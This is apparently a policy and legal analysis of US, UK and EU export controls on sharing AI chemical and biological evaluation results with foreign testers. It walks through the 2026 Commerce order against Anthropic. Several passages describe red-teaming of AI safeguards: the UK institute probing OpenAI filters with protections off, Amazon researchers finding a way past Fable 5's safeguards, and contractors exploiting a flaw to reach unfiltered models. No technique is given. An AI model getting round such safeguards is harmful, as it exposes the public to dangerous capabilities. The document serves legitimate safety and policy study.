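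Staff training should cover the less obvious releases, such as a shared screen, a spoken explanation or a correction in the margin. An auditor can check the plan by comparing the access records with the list of authorised people and reclassifying a sample of files that the team had marked as uncontrolled. If the auditor finds an unlicensed release, the company should consider reporting it promptly, which may lower the fine.

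### Internal models without safeguards

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks before its release, when it lacks some of the safeguards the public version will have. Just Security warns that a deemed export may occur if a foreign employee asks such a model a question and receives controlled information, even though no colleague sent him anything. An employee who uses the same model only to write software is unlikely to cause this problem.

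Testers sometimes need a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has trained or configured not to refuse. They can't learn much about a model's knowledge of toxins if it refuses every question about them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how the outside biosecurity group tested an OpenAI model with and without safeguards. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the unrestricted version only to named testers and leaving the biological filters on for everyone else.

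That arrangement depends on controlling passwords and access keys well. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that for about two weeks they could access models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it, but a control plan would also require it to find out what information the contractors had received.

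### US-only teams and the DNA screening study

The simplest way to avoid deemed exports is to let only US persons work on the test. A company that admits only citizens goes further than the law requires, because green card holders and refugees also count as US persons. It may also violate US employment law, which restricts discrimination by citizenship. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such a company also loses foreign specialists.

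One example of international work is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier paper from the same project, calls synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. The team wanted to know whether AI could "paraphrase" a hazardous protein, changing its sequence enough to escape screening while trying to preserve its function.

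According to Microsoft's summary of the work, the screening tools missed thousands of the synthetic variants. The researchers then worked with the providers to repair the tools. In a second trial, according to the engineering publication GlobalSpec, the repaired tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. The sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear whether the proteins would have worked.

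An American-only team would have excluded some of the authors, who included researchers at Swiss and British institutions. Removing the sequences from the material would have left the providers with only a failure rate, which would hardly have been enough to repair their software. Bloomfield and colleagues do not report that export law delayed the project or that the team needed a licence.

One research team published its findings but restricted access to the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva non-profit, handles access requests. It checks who the applicants are and why they want the material, and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous tiers.

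Restricted data of this kind is not "published" under the EAR, so the usual country rules apply to any sequence that counts as controlled technology. Switzerland and the United Kingdom both belong to the Australia Group, so an American researcher could share most such sequences with colleagues in either country without a licence.

### Harmless proxies and bare scores

A team that wants to keep its foreign members can instead test the model on engineering a harmless organism, because everyone can usually read those transcripts. The developer then has to assume that the model would do about as well with a dangerous one. This assumption is reasonable for general laboratory skills, but weaker for a step that is difficult only because of a peculiarity of the dangerous organism.

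Sharing scores without transcripts lets the team keep the dangerous test, but people who see only the scores may misread them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. O3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology troubleshooting test that asked for a single correct answer to each question. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required the models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 only 35. A foreign colleague who received the first pair of scores without a description of the test could have wrongly concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

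Even well-explained scores may leave out the decisive evidence for a finding. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. That finding depended mostly on red-teaming, in which the model failed to show enough strategic judgement and expert-level creativity. A foreign reviewer who wanted to challenge it would need to see at least part of the red-teaming conversations.

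### What STREAM asks developers to disclose

Redaction lets developers disclose more than a bare score but less than a full transcript. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, sets out what a developer should publish and what it may leave out. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

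Under the standard's 28 criteria, a report should explain which threat a test relates to, how many questions it has, who wrote and graded them, which safeguards were active, and how human experts performed. It should also state what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. None of this requires describing how to make a weapon, so export controls should rarely prevent a developer from publishing it.

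Two criteria are harder to meet safely: providing an example question and answer, and detailing how the testers drew out the model's abilities. STREAM lets a developer redact major parts of the example if readers can still judge how complex the task is. In STREAM's illustration, the question asks for a way to modify a pathogen. The paper redacts the pathogen, the trait and more than 1,000 words of the answer, but keeps the general structure and states that the question is of roughly average difficulty.

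A developer that withholds other sensitive details can still satisfy the criterion by giving them to an independent party and publishing that party's statement. McCaslin and colleagues suggest an AI safety or security institute for this role. Under export law, a developer would need DDTC's permission to give the British institute technical data about a militarised agent, but not to give it to an American evaluator if only US persons there read it.

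Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They grouped the results under 23 criteria and found that at least one report met 16 of them, fully or in part. No report gave an example question or full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The researchers suggest that security concerns may explain both gaps.

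Some of the other gaps had little to do with security. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although one comparison used two versions of the same test. The expert scores were already public, so export controls cannot explain why the report left them out.

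STREAM's first version does not cover red-teaming or trials of how much a model helps people, so developers have the least guidance on reporting these tests. Both produce long, detailed transcripts, which are the hardest results to redact and are more likely than multiple-choice answers to contain controlled information.

### Access by tiers

Different readers can also receive different versions of the same material. All staff might see the scores, while only a vetted group sees the redacted transcripts and only a few authorised people see the complete files. Developers already use a similar approach for their products. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that OpenAI has a trusted-user programme for its GPT-Rosalind model and Anthropic has one for Claude Science.

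A proposal for pathogen data goes into more detail. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, suggest five "Biosecurity Data Levels" for data that developers might use to train biological AI models. The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the higher levels | Open, with optional monitoring |
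| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and evasion of detection, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | How variants become more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand |

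Under the proposal, most biological data would stay at level 0. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. The rules would apply only to new data.

Some evidence suggests that restricting training data limits what a model can do. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, predicted poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. Its predictions improved when researchers later trained it on human viruses. However, some models can reportedly predict how well a virus will thrive from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If that approach works widely, the levels would need revision.

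For levels 3 and 4, they propose "trusted research environments", secure systems in which scientists run code on data they cannot take away. An evaluation team could use a similar system to let a British statistician run a program over a folder of controlled transcripts and receive only counts and averages, which contain nothing controlled. Showing him the transcripts would be a release, however secure the system was.

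The levels measure how much the data could add to a model's dangerous abilities. The export rules depend on the listed item, the recipient and the destination, so the levels would not replace an export classification.

### Sharing results with government institutes

American developers work with two government institutes in particular, one of which is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic lists red-teaming with CAISI among the biological tests in a February 2026 system card, the public report that accompanies a model. Giving CAISI a controlled transcript inside the United States is not an export if only US persons read it.

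The UK AI Security Institute is a foreign person under American law. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes unusually close cooperation with it. From May 2025, the institute's team looked for ways around the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of its safeguards, helpful-only models and internal guidance on biological misuse. It also switched off some protections during testing and let the team read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations.

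The institute and OpenAI met about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI changed its safeguards and built new test configurations in response. By the end, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

OpenAI's account does not mention export control, so it is unclear whether the company obtained a licence or concluded that it did not need one. Much of the information described, such as how a filter works, would probably not need a licence under the biological rules. The vulnerability reports went from Britain to the United States, so American law would not treat sending them as an export, though British law might apply. The main risk would have been disclosing technical data about militarised agents, which an engineer could easily do in a weekly meeting while explaining why a filter had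 failed. To cover such disclosures, the company would have needed a technical assistance agreement or a licence before the meetings began.

Classification adds further restrictions when a government uses classified information to design a test. Officials may know which steps past weapons programmes failed at, and could use that knowledge to write much better questions. The questions, the model's answers and the graders' comments might then be classified. The developer would have to install the model on a system approved for classified information instead of using its ordinary servers.

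At that point, being a US person is no longer enough to read the results. Readers must have a security clearance and a need to know, as with Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, and green card holders are not normally eligible for a clearance. Sharing the results with the British institute would require the US government's agreement, even if the developer already held a licence for unclassified data.

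The engineers who repair the safeguards may have no clearance either. Officials can give them an unclassified summary, for example that the model helps too much with a certain category of agent. The engineers can then strengthen the filters for the whole category, but they may block legitimate research because they do not know which answers caused the concern.

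## Is giving a foreign national access to a model an export?

In most of the cases so far, one person shows or sends a file to another. But a British tester in San Francisco can also receive controlled information by questioning the model himself. That might be an export under US law for two different reasons. The model's answer may contain controlled information, in which case his employer releases it to him just as it would by emailing him the same words. Or the employer may release the model itself by letting him use it, whatever he asks.

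If the tester asks the model to correct his grammar, the answer contains nothing controlled, so a licence could be required only on the argument that giving him access is itself an export. The Commerce Department acted on that argument in June 2026, and Anthropic responded by switching off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### Can a model's answer be an export?

Lawyers at the Law Reform Institute set out the case for treating answers as exports in Just Security. Their argument has five premises:

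1. Controlled information is controlled even if a model wrote it.
2. Current models can produce information that meets those definitions.
3. The exclusions for public information do not cover every answer.
4. When such an answer reaches a foreign person, somebody has exported it.
5. The exporter is the company that built the model and gave the user access to it.

If all five are true, American developers may already be exporters who need licences, even if they never meant their models to have these abilities.

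To find out whether models produce such information, the institute worked with a specialist who used to assess for DDTC whether items fell under the ITAR. They questioned publicly available models from four leading American developers, directly and without jailbreaks, about several categories of defence articles on the US Munitions List. In at least one category, each model produced information that the team thought would probably qualify as technical data.

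This shows that the problem can arise, but not how often. The institute withheld the categories to avoid helping anyone get around the ITAR, and its article doesn't give the number of questions or the rate of refusals. One model may have produced technical data once and another many times. Nobody built anything to check the answers. The article also doesn't explain how the team made sure the answers went beyond public information, which the ITAR would not control. Because the tests covered only the ITAR, they are not evidence about natural pathogens, which fall under the EAR. On the other hand, a team that asks plain questions probably finds less than a red-teamer would.

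### Who is the exporter?

When an engineer emails a drawing abroad, the exporter is plainly the engineer or her employer. The exporter is less clear with a model, because the user writes the prompt, the model generates the reply, and perhaps nobody at the company reads either.

The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The ITAR do not define the term but use it for whoever controls the export and carries it out. Just Security rules out the foreign user, because the user is the recipient whose access creates the need for a licence. That leaves the company, which decides who gets an account, whether to screen users and which safeguards to install. The company's control is imperfect, but the institute finds no better candidate. Because civil liability is strict, a company could not automatically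 escape a fine by showing that the user had jailbroken the model.

The institute applies this reasoning only to closed models, which the developer runs on its own behalf. If a developer has published the weights, a foreign government can run the model on its own computers without the answers passing through the United States.

When a team tests a model, the exporter may change from one step to the next. If an American tester writes the prompt and forwards the answer to a British colleague, she or her employer exports it by choosing to send it. If the colleague is on the developer's staff and writes the prompt himself, then by the institute's reasoning the developer is the exporter. It is less clear who the exporter is when a contractor's foreign analyst uses an account supplied by the developer, because the developer runs the model but the contractor chose the analyst. The developer and contractor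 ought to agree in their contract which of them checks nationalities and which applies for licences.

One objection is that nobody can "determine and control" the sending of something when they know neither its content nor its recipient. A telephone company, for example, doesn't export the technical secrets its customers discuss. But a model composes new text instead of only carrying customers' words, so an AI company is in some ways more like a consultancy that answers clients' questions. Unlike a consultant, though, the company may not know what its answers contain.

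Companies would also find it hard to comply, because users can lie about their nationality and location. Just Security presents the problem as a trilemma. A company cannot have an expert classify each answer while the user waits, blocking every subject on the control lists would make the model far less useful to engineers and students, and running the model without such checks risks a violation. The regulations may cover chatbots even if they are unworkable, and the agencies have not said otherwise, though the difficulty could be a sign that the regulations were never meant to apply to them.

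Chinese developers offer capable models without comparable restrictions, so an American control might keep little information from a determined foreign user. The EAR lets BIS relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but only item by item, and a model can produce information about thousands of items. The availability of foreign models is a reason for BIS to change the rule, but a company cannot use it as a defence under the present one.

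The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Mark and Scher conclude that it probably protects a language model's text as the product of a tool, even if the model itself is not a speaker. A government that required a licence for every answer on a listed subject would therefore have to defend a restriction on speech.

A developer can rely least on these doubts in a capability evaluation. It picks the testers, can ask their nationality, gives them a model without its usual safeguards, and expects some of the answers to be dangerous, so it cannot plausibly say that it had no control over what was sent or to whom. Whatever the law is for public chatbots, a developer would be unwise to let a foreign tester obtain controlled answers that the developer could not lawfully email to that person.

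### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity. The dispute that followed was about hacking rather than CBRN weapons, but the legal theory behind it would apply to any dangerous capability.

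Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had also approved the release.

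Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of the safeguards, and their report reached the government. The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the order was a reluctant last resort against a grave danger. Anthropic replied that the fault was narrow and that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

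Anthropic later tested other models on the findings in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same software flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the most serious result. If those results are right, the failure gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the safeguards had still failed, and the government may have worried about what else would get past them.

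On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement expressly included deemed exports, so it covered Anthropic's foreign staff in California. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

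Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Two further letters then relaxed the requirement:

| Date of letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees |
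| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing the models. He kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners that the government had approved. OpenAI launched its model under this similar limit even though no one has reported that it received such an order.

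Lutnick ended the requirement on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes this wording, which contains no concession about the department's legal power. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic continued to consult the government about which partners could use Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence.

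### Did Commerce have the power to issue the order?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this through an "is-informed letter", which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

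Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign person in the world. Because that includes people who are not Chinese intelligence officers, such as a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office, the government would have to argue that users anywhere might pass their access on. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. If that possibility alone were enough, the section's list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

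The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act and lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The provision fits a worldwide order better because it does not depend on a military intelligence user in a listed country, but Congress attached procedures to it. Four House members wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the statute required.

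Even if Commerce met the conditions of both provisions, it would still have to show that there was an export to license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that neither provision establishes that access to a model is an export.

It is also unclear what the controlled item was. Rozenshtein distinguishes the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, and giving someone a copy would probably be a release. But users never receive the weights of a model that stays on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the foreign employees who work with them. According to GAO, the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the most advanced models on the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Lutnick did not rely on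 it.

Outputs would be a better basis for a control in one respect, because a user plainly sees them. But Lutnick's order named the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify the controlled items that those outputs would help someone develop or use. Harvard Law Review adds that an output does not exist until the model produces it, so banning all future use bans potential access to information. The Law Reform Institute's argument therefore cannot easily support the order, even if it is right about individual outputs.

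### Is using a model a release of the model?

Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sees the prompt and the reply, but not the weights, architecture or source code. That person has at most potential access to the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release. On the ordinary reading, then, using the model does not release it.

BIS took a similar view of cloud services in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau's position is that a company makes no export when it runs software on an American server and lets people abroad use it. This holds only if the users cannot download the software and do not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. Most users of a hosted model meet these conditions, but a user whose answer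 contains controlled technology does not. The opinions therefore support developers' case that giving access is not an export, but they do not protect developers whose models give such answers.

The EAR's treatment of software also favours Anthropic. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can barely follow. Showing source code to a foreign person in the United States can be a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review reasons that if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it should not make giving access to a model one either. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country has long counted as an export. But a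 user in London who queries a hosted model receives no code of either kind.

Commerce's best reply is that foreign users could distill a model by sending it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. Enough answers may transfer much of what makes a model valuable, even though the weights never leave the server. But an order against all foreign use covers much more than distillation. A tester who asks a few hundred questions cannot copy the model, and even with a distiller, it would be hard to say which of a million questions completed the release.

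Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have relied on the EAR's exclusion for published software, since anyone could sign up to use Fable 5. This is less convincing than arguing that Anthropic released nothing, because if using a model does not reveal it to the user, then letting the public use it does not publish it either.

The government might also be able to use sanctions law. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Commerce acted under a different statute and probably could not adopt the Treasury's broader reading of what counts as a transaction.

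### Congress, the government's defence and the lawsuit

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, which evaluations and red-team reports the department had used, and who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same abilities, what would persuade Commerce to lift the order, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

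Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, answered some of this at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. In his prepared statement (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*), he asked for more than twice as much money for enforcement and did not mention the order, but members asked about it. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When Representative Pramila Jayapal pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department.

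According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That does not necessarily contradict Kessler, since a model can be risky despite strong safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell how CAISI weighed the model's risks against its safeguards without seeing the assessment.

Kessler also said that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, because is-informed letters do not go through the same process as licence applications. This is a reasonable defence of the order under section 744.22, but it does not obviously answer the House members' point about the emerging technology provision, which they believed had its own process.

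Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary arrangement that lets developers give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part, so a developer might reasonably doubt how voluntary the arrangement is. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Asked whether public rules for evaluating frontier models would follow, Kessler said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*).

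The courts never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, claiming among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports that the company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Commerce could therefore try the same theory again with no ruling against it.

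### Remote access rules since the order

Congress was already considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give Commerce clearer authority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The official summary on CongressDocket defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. A British tester in San Francisco who used a model on a server in Virginia would seem to meet this definition if the model was a controlled item.

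Critics of the June order, including Mayer Brown, see the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this power. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have. The Senate version is also narrower. It covers cloud infrastructure services, a term that IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calls too restrictive even for rented chips. The bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

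BIS issued its own rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the rule requires a licence for exporting the chips, BIS did not have to declare that using a computer remotely is an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on cloud services but does not entirely overturn it. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

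The November rule thus leaves the legal status of a foreign tester's use of a hosted model much as it was before June. Under the older guidance, such use is not in itself an export, but BIS has shown that it may send a developer a letter that assumes it is. Few companies would defy such a letter to test the question in court, given the penalties and the limits on legal challenges.

### What the case means for evaluators

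Amazon's researchers reported a safeguard failure, as evaluators are supposed to do. Within three days of Fable 5's release, the government had put a licence requirement on the model they had tested. An evaluator's report that contains no controlled information can be sent to anyone, but it may still lead the government to control the model it describes.

The first people to lose access may be those who could help repair the fault. The order shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers and would have required a licence before the UK AI Security Institute could use either model again. When Lutnick relaxed the requirement on 26 June, he let Anthropic's foreign employees return to Mythos 5 but not to Fable 5, the model whose safeguards had failed. Anthropic described the outside bodies the government approved that day as US organisations, so foreign institutes presumably had to wait for the withdrawal.

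A testing team with foreign members should therefore plan for a sudden loss of access. It can save results as it goes and make sure at least one US person knows each test well enough to finish it. Having a US person ready would not have helped in June, when Anthropic cut off Americans as well. A developer that had already checked its testers' nationalities might be able to keep a separate service open for those who are US persons.

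Evaluators also have more reason to describe a failure precisely, since officials may act on their words within days. There is no agreed severity scale, but Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the method. A report comparing the tested model with older public ones would have addressed June's main factual dispute before the order went out.

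Such reports are likely to reach the government more often. Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to give them earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. If an outside tester tells only the developer about a failure, the government will probably learn of it too, and the House members' questions show that Congress may ask who wrote the report.

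If a biological test produced a similar finding, Commerce could rely on the EAR's catch-all rule for chemical and biological weapons. That rule applies worldwide, so it would suit such an order better than the provision on military intelligence. Commerce would still have to show that letting a foreign person use the model is an export.

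## How do other countries' laws treat the same sharing?

Other governments control much the same know-how as the United States does. They differ most in how they treat sharing it with a foreign colleague in the same country. Suppose an evaluator outside the United States has a transcript with non-public know-how for producing a listed pathogen. She shows it to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa and later emails it to a partner institute in the United States. If she worked in San Francisco, she would need a licence to show it to the Brazilian, because Brazil is outside the Australia Group, but not to send it to a partner in London.

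### What the Australia Group has agreed

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (27 March 2026) is the common basis for its members' controls on these organisms. The British, European and Australian lists use the same entry numbers as the American list, 1C351 and 1E001. A compliance officer in California and one in London would therefore usually classify the transcript the same way.

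In 2002 the members agreed to control intangible transfers, meaning information shared by email, telephone or word of mouth. The Group's common lists cover technology directly associated with a listed pathogen, including technical assistance such as training or advice. They exclude public information and basic scientific research.

However, the Group defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country, so a member can keep its commitments without any rule about sharing information with foreign colleagues inside the country. Many members have no such rule. The United States and Australia chose to adopt one.

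The Group's lists have no legal force until a government writes them into national law. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the lists and guidelines as practical detail for obligations set elsewhere, mainly in the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council Resolution 1540. Members also follow a "no undercut" policy. If one has refused an export, another should consult it before approving an essentially identical one.

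The Group has announced no common control on AI models or their outputs. Each government decides whether letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export. Smith and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a tool for running the controls, for instance to classify items or screen recipients. They report that transfers of controlled software and technology in the life sciences are growing, which makes such tools more attractive to licensing offices.

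### United Kingdom

British export law is concerned with where information goes and seldom with the recipient's nationality. The main rules are in the Export Control Order 2008 and the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation, which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the European Union. Northern Ireland applies the EU's current regulation. Emailing listed technology abroad or describing it by telephone to someone abroad is an export. Showing it to someone in Britain is not, so the evaluator can normally show the transcript to her Brazilian colleague there without a licence.

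The British definition of an export also includes making technology available in electronic form to people abroad. An evaluator who gives a team in Washington access to a shared folder may therefore have exported the transcript in it, even if nobody has opened it. A company used to the American rule, under which a file is not released until a foreign person opens it, could miss this.

Emailing the transcript to the American institute needs a licence. Britain relies on general licences rather than a country chart like the American one, and any registered exporter can use a general licence if its conditions are met. One of them, inherited from the EU, covers many dual-use exports to the United States and other close partners. It excludes the listed pathogens and toxins themselves, so the evaluator would have to check whether it also excludes know-how about them. If it does, she would apply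 to the Export Control Joint Unit, the government's licensing office, whose long-standing target is to decide 70 per cent of applications within 20 working days.

The United Kingdom has separate rules on help with weapons of mass destruction, and these do cover conversations inside the country. A person needs a licence to pass on technology if the government has told her that it may be meant for such a weapon outside the United Kingdom, or if she knows or has grounds to suspect this. Similar rules apply to technical assistance for people abroad. Both sets of rules apply whether or not the technology is on a control list.

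An ordinary evaluation gives no grounds to suspect a weapons programme. But the rules define weapons purposes to include the "detection" and "identification" of weapons as well as their production, so a defensive project can still fall under the rules. A team should therefore ask the licensing office before sharing biodefence work with a foreign agency.

British law also exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", using the same words as EU law. A confidential transcript is not in the public domain, and an evaluation does not look much like basic research, since its practical aim is to find out whether a model could help an attacker. The Dutch court in the H5N1 case reasoned the same way, though its view does not bind a British court.

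Under an unusual safeguard in Britain's Export Control Act 2002, ministers may not make an order that regulates communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or the publication of information, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it must. A researcher could use this provision to challenge a new British rule that stopped her from publishing a test report. American exporters have no such provision and have to rely on the First Amendment.

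### What British law means for the AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute can put foreign nationals on a London team and let them read the results of its own tests without a licence for each nationality. It cannot share controlled material from an American developer as freely, because the American reexport rules still apply in London.

British controls apply when the institute sends information out of the country, including to a developer in California. The institute can send a vulnerability report without a licence if the report has no hazardous content. If the report quotes the model's working answer, British law controls the transfer, even though American law does not treat it as an export.

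Prompts can be exports too. When a biologist in London questions a model on an American server, her prompts leave the United Kingdom. Most contain nothing controlled, but if she enters unpublished know-how to test whether the model can correct or extend it, she sends listed technology abroad before the model answers.

The institute may be better placed than a company to argue that it does not need the licence. It is part of a government department, and under a long-standing rule of interpretation, an Act of Parliament binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by clear implication. The same argument may not cover transfers made by a private contractor working for the institute.

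The institute announced in 2024 that it would open an office in San Francisco. If staff there send a controlled transcript to London, they are exporting it from the United States, even if they are all British and wrote every question themselves.

### European Union

The EU's dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences. It treats intangible transfers much as British law does, so an evaluator in Berlin may show the transcript to a Brazilian colleague who lives there. She may also email it to Paris, since most dual-use items move freely between member states. The exceptions are especially sensitive items listed in a short annex, including ricin and saxitoxin, which American law also treats more strictly.

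Sending the transcript to the United States is an export and needs authorisation. The EU's general authorisation for close partners, on which the British version is based, raises the same question about pathogen know-how.

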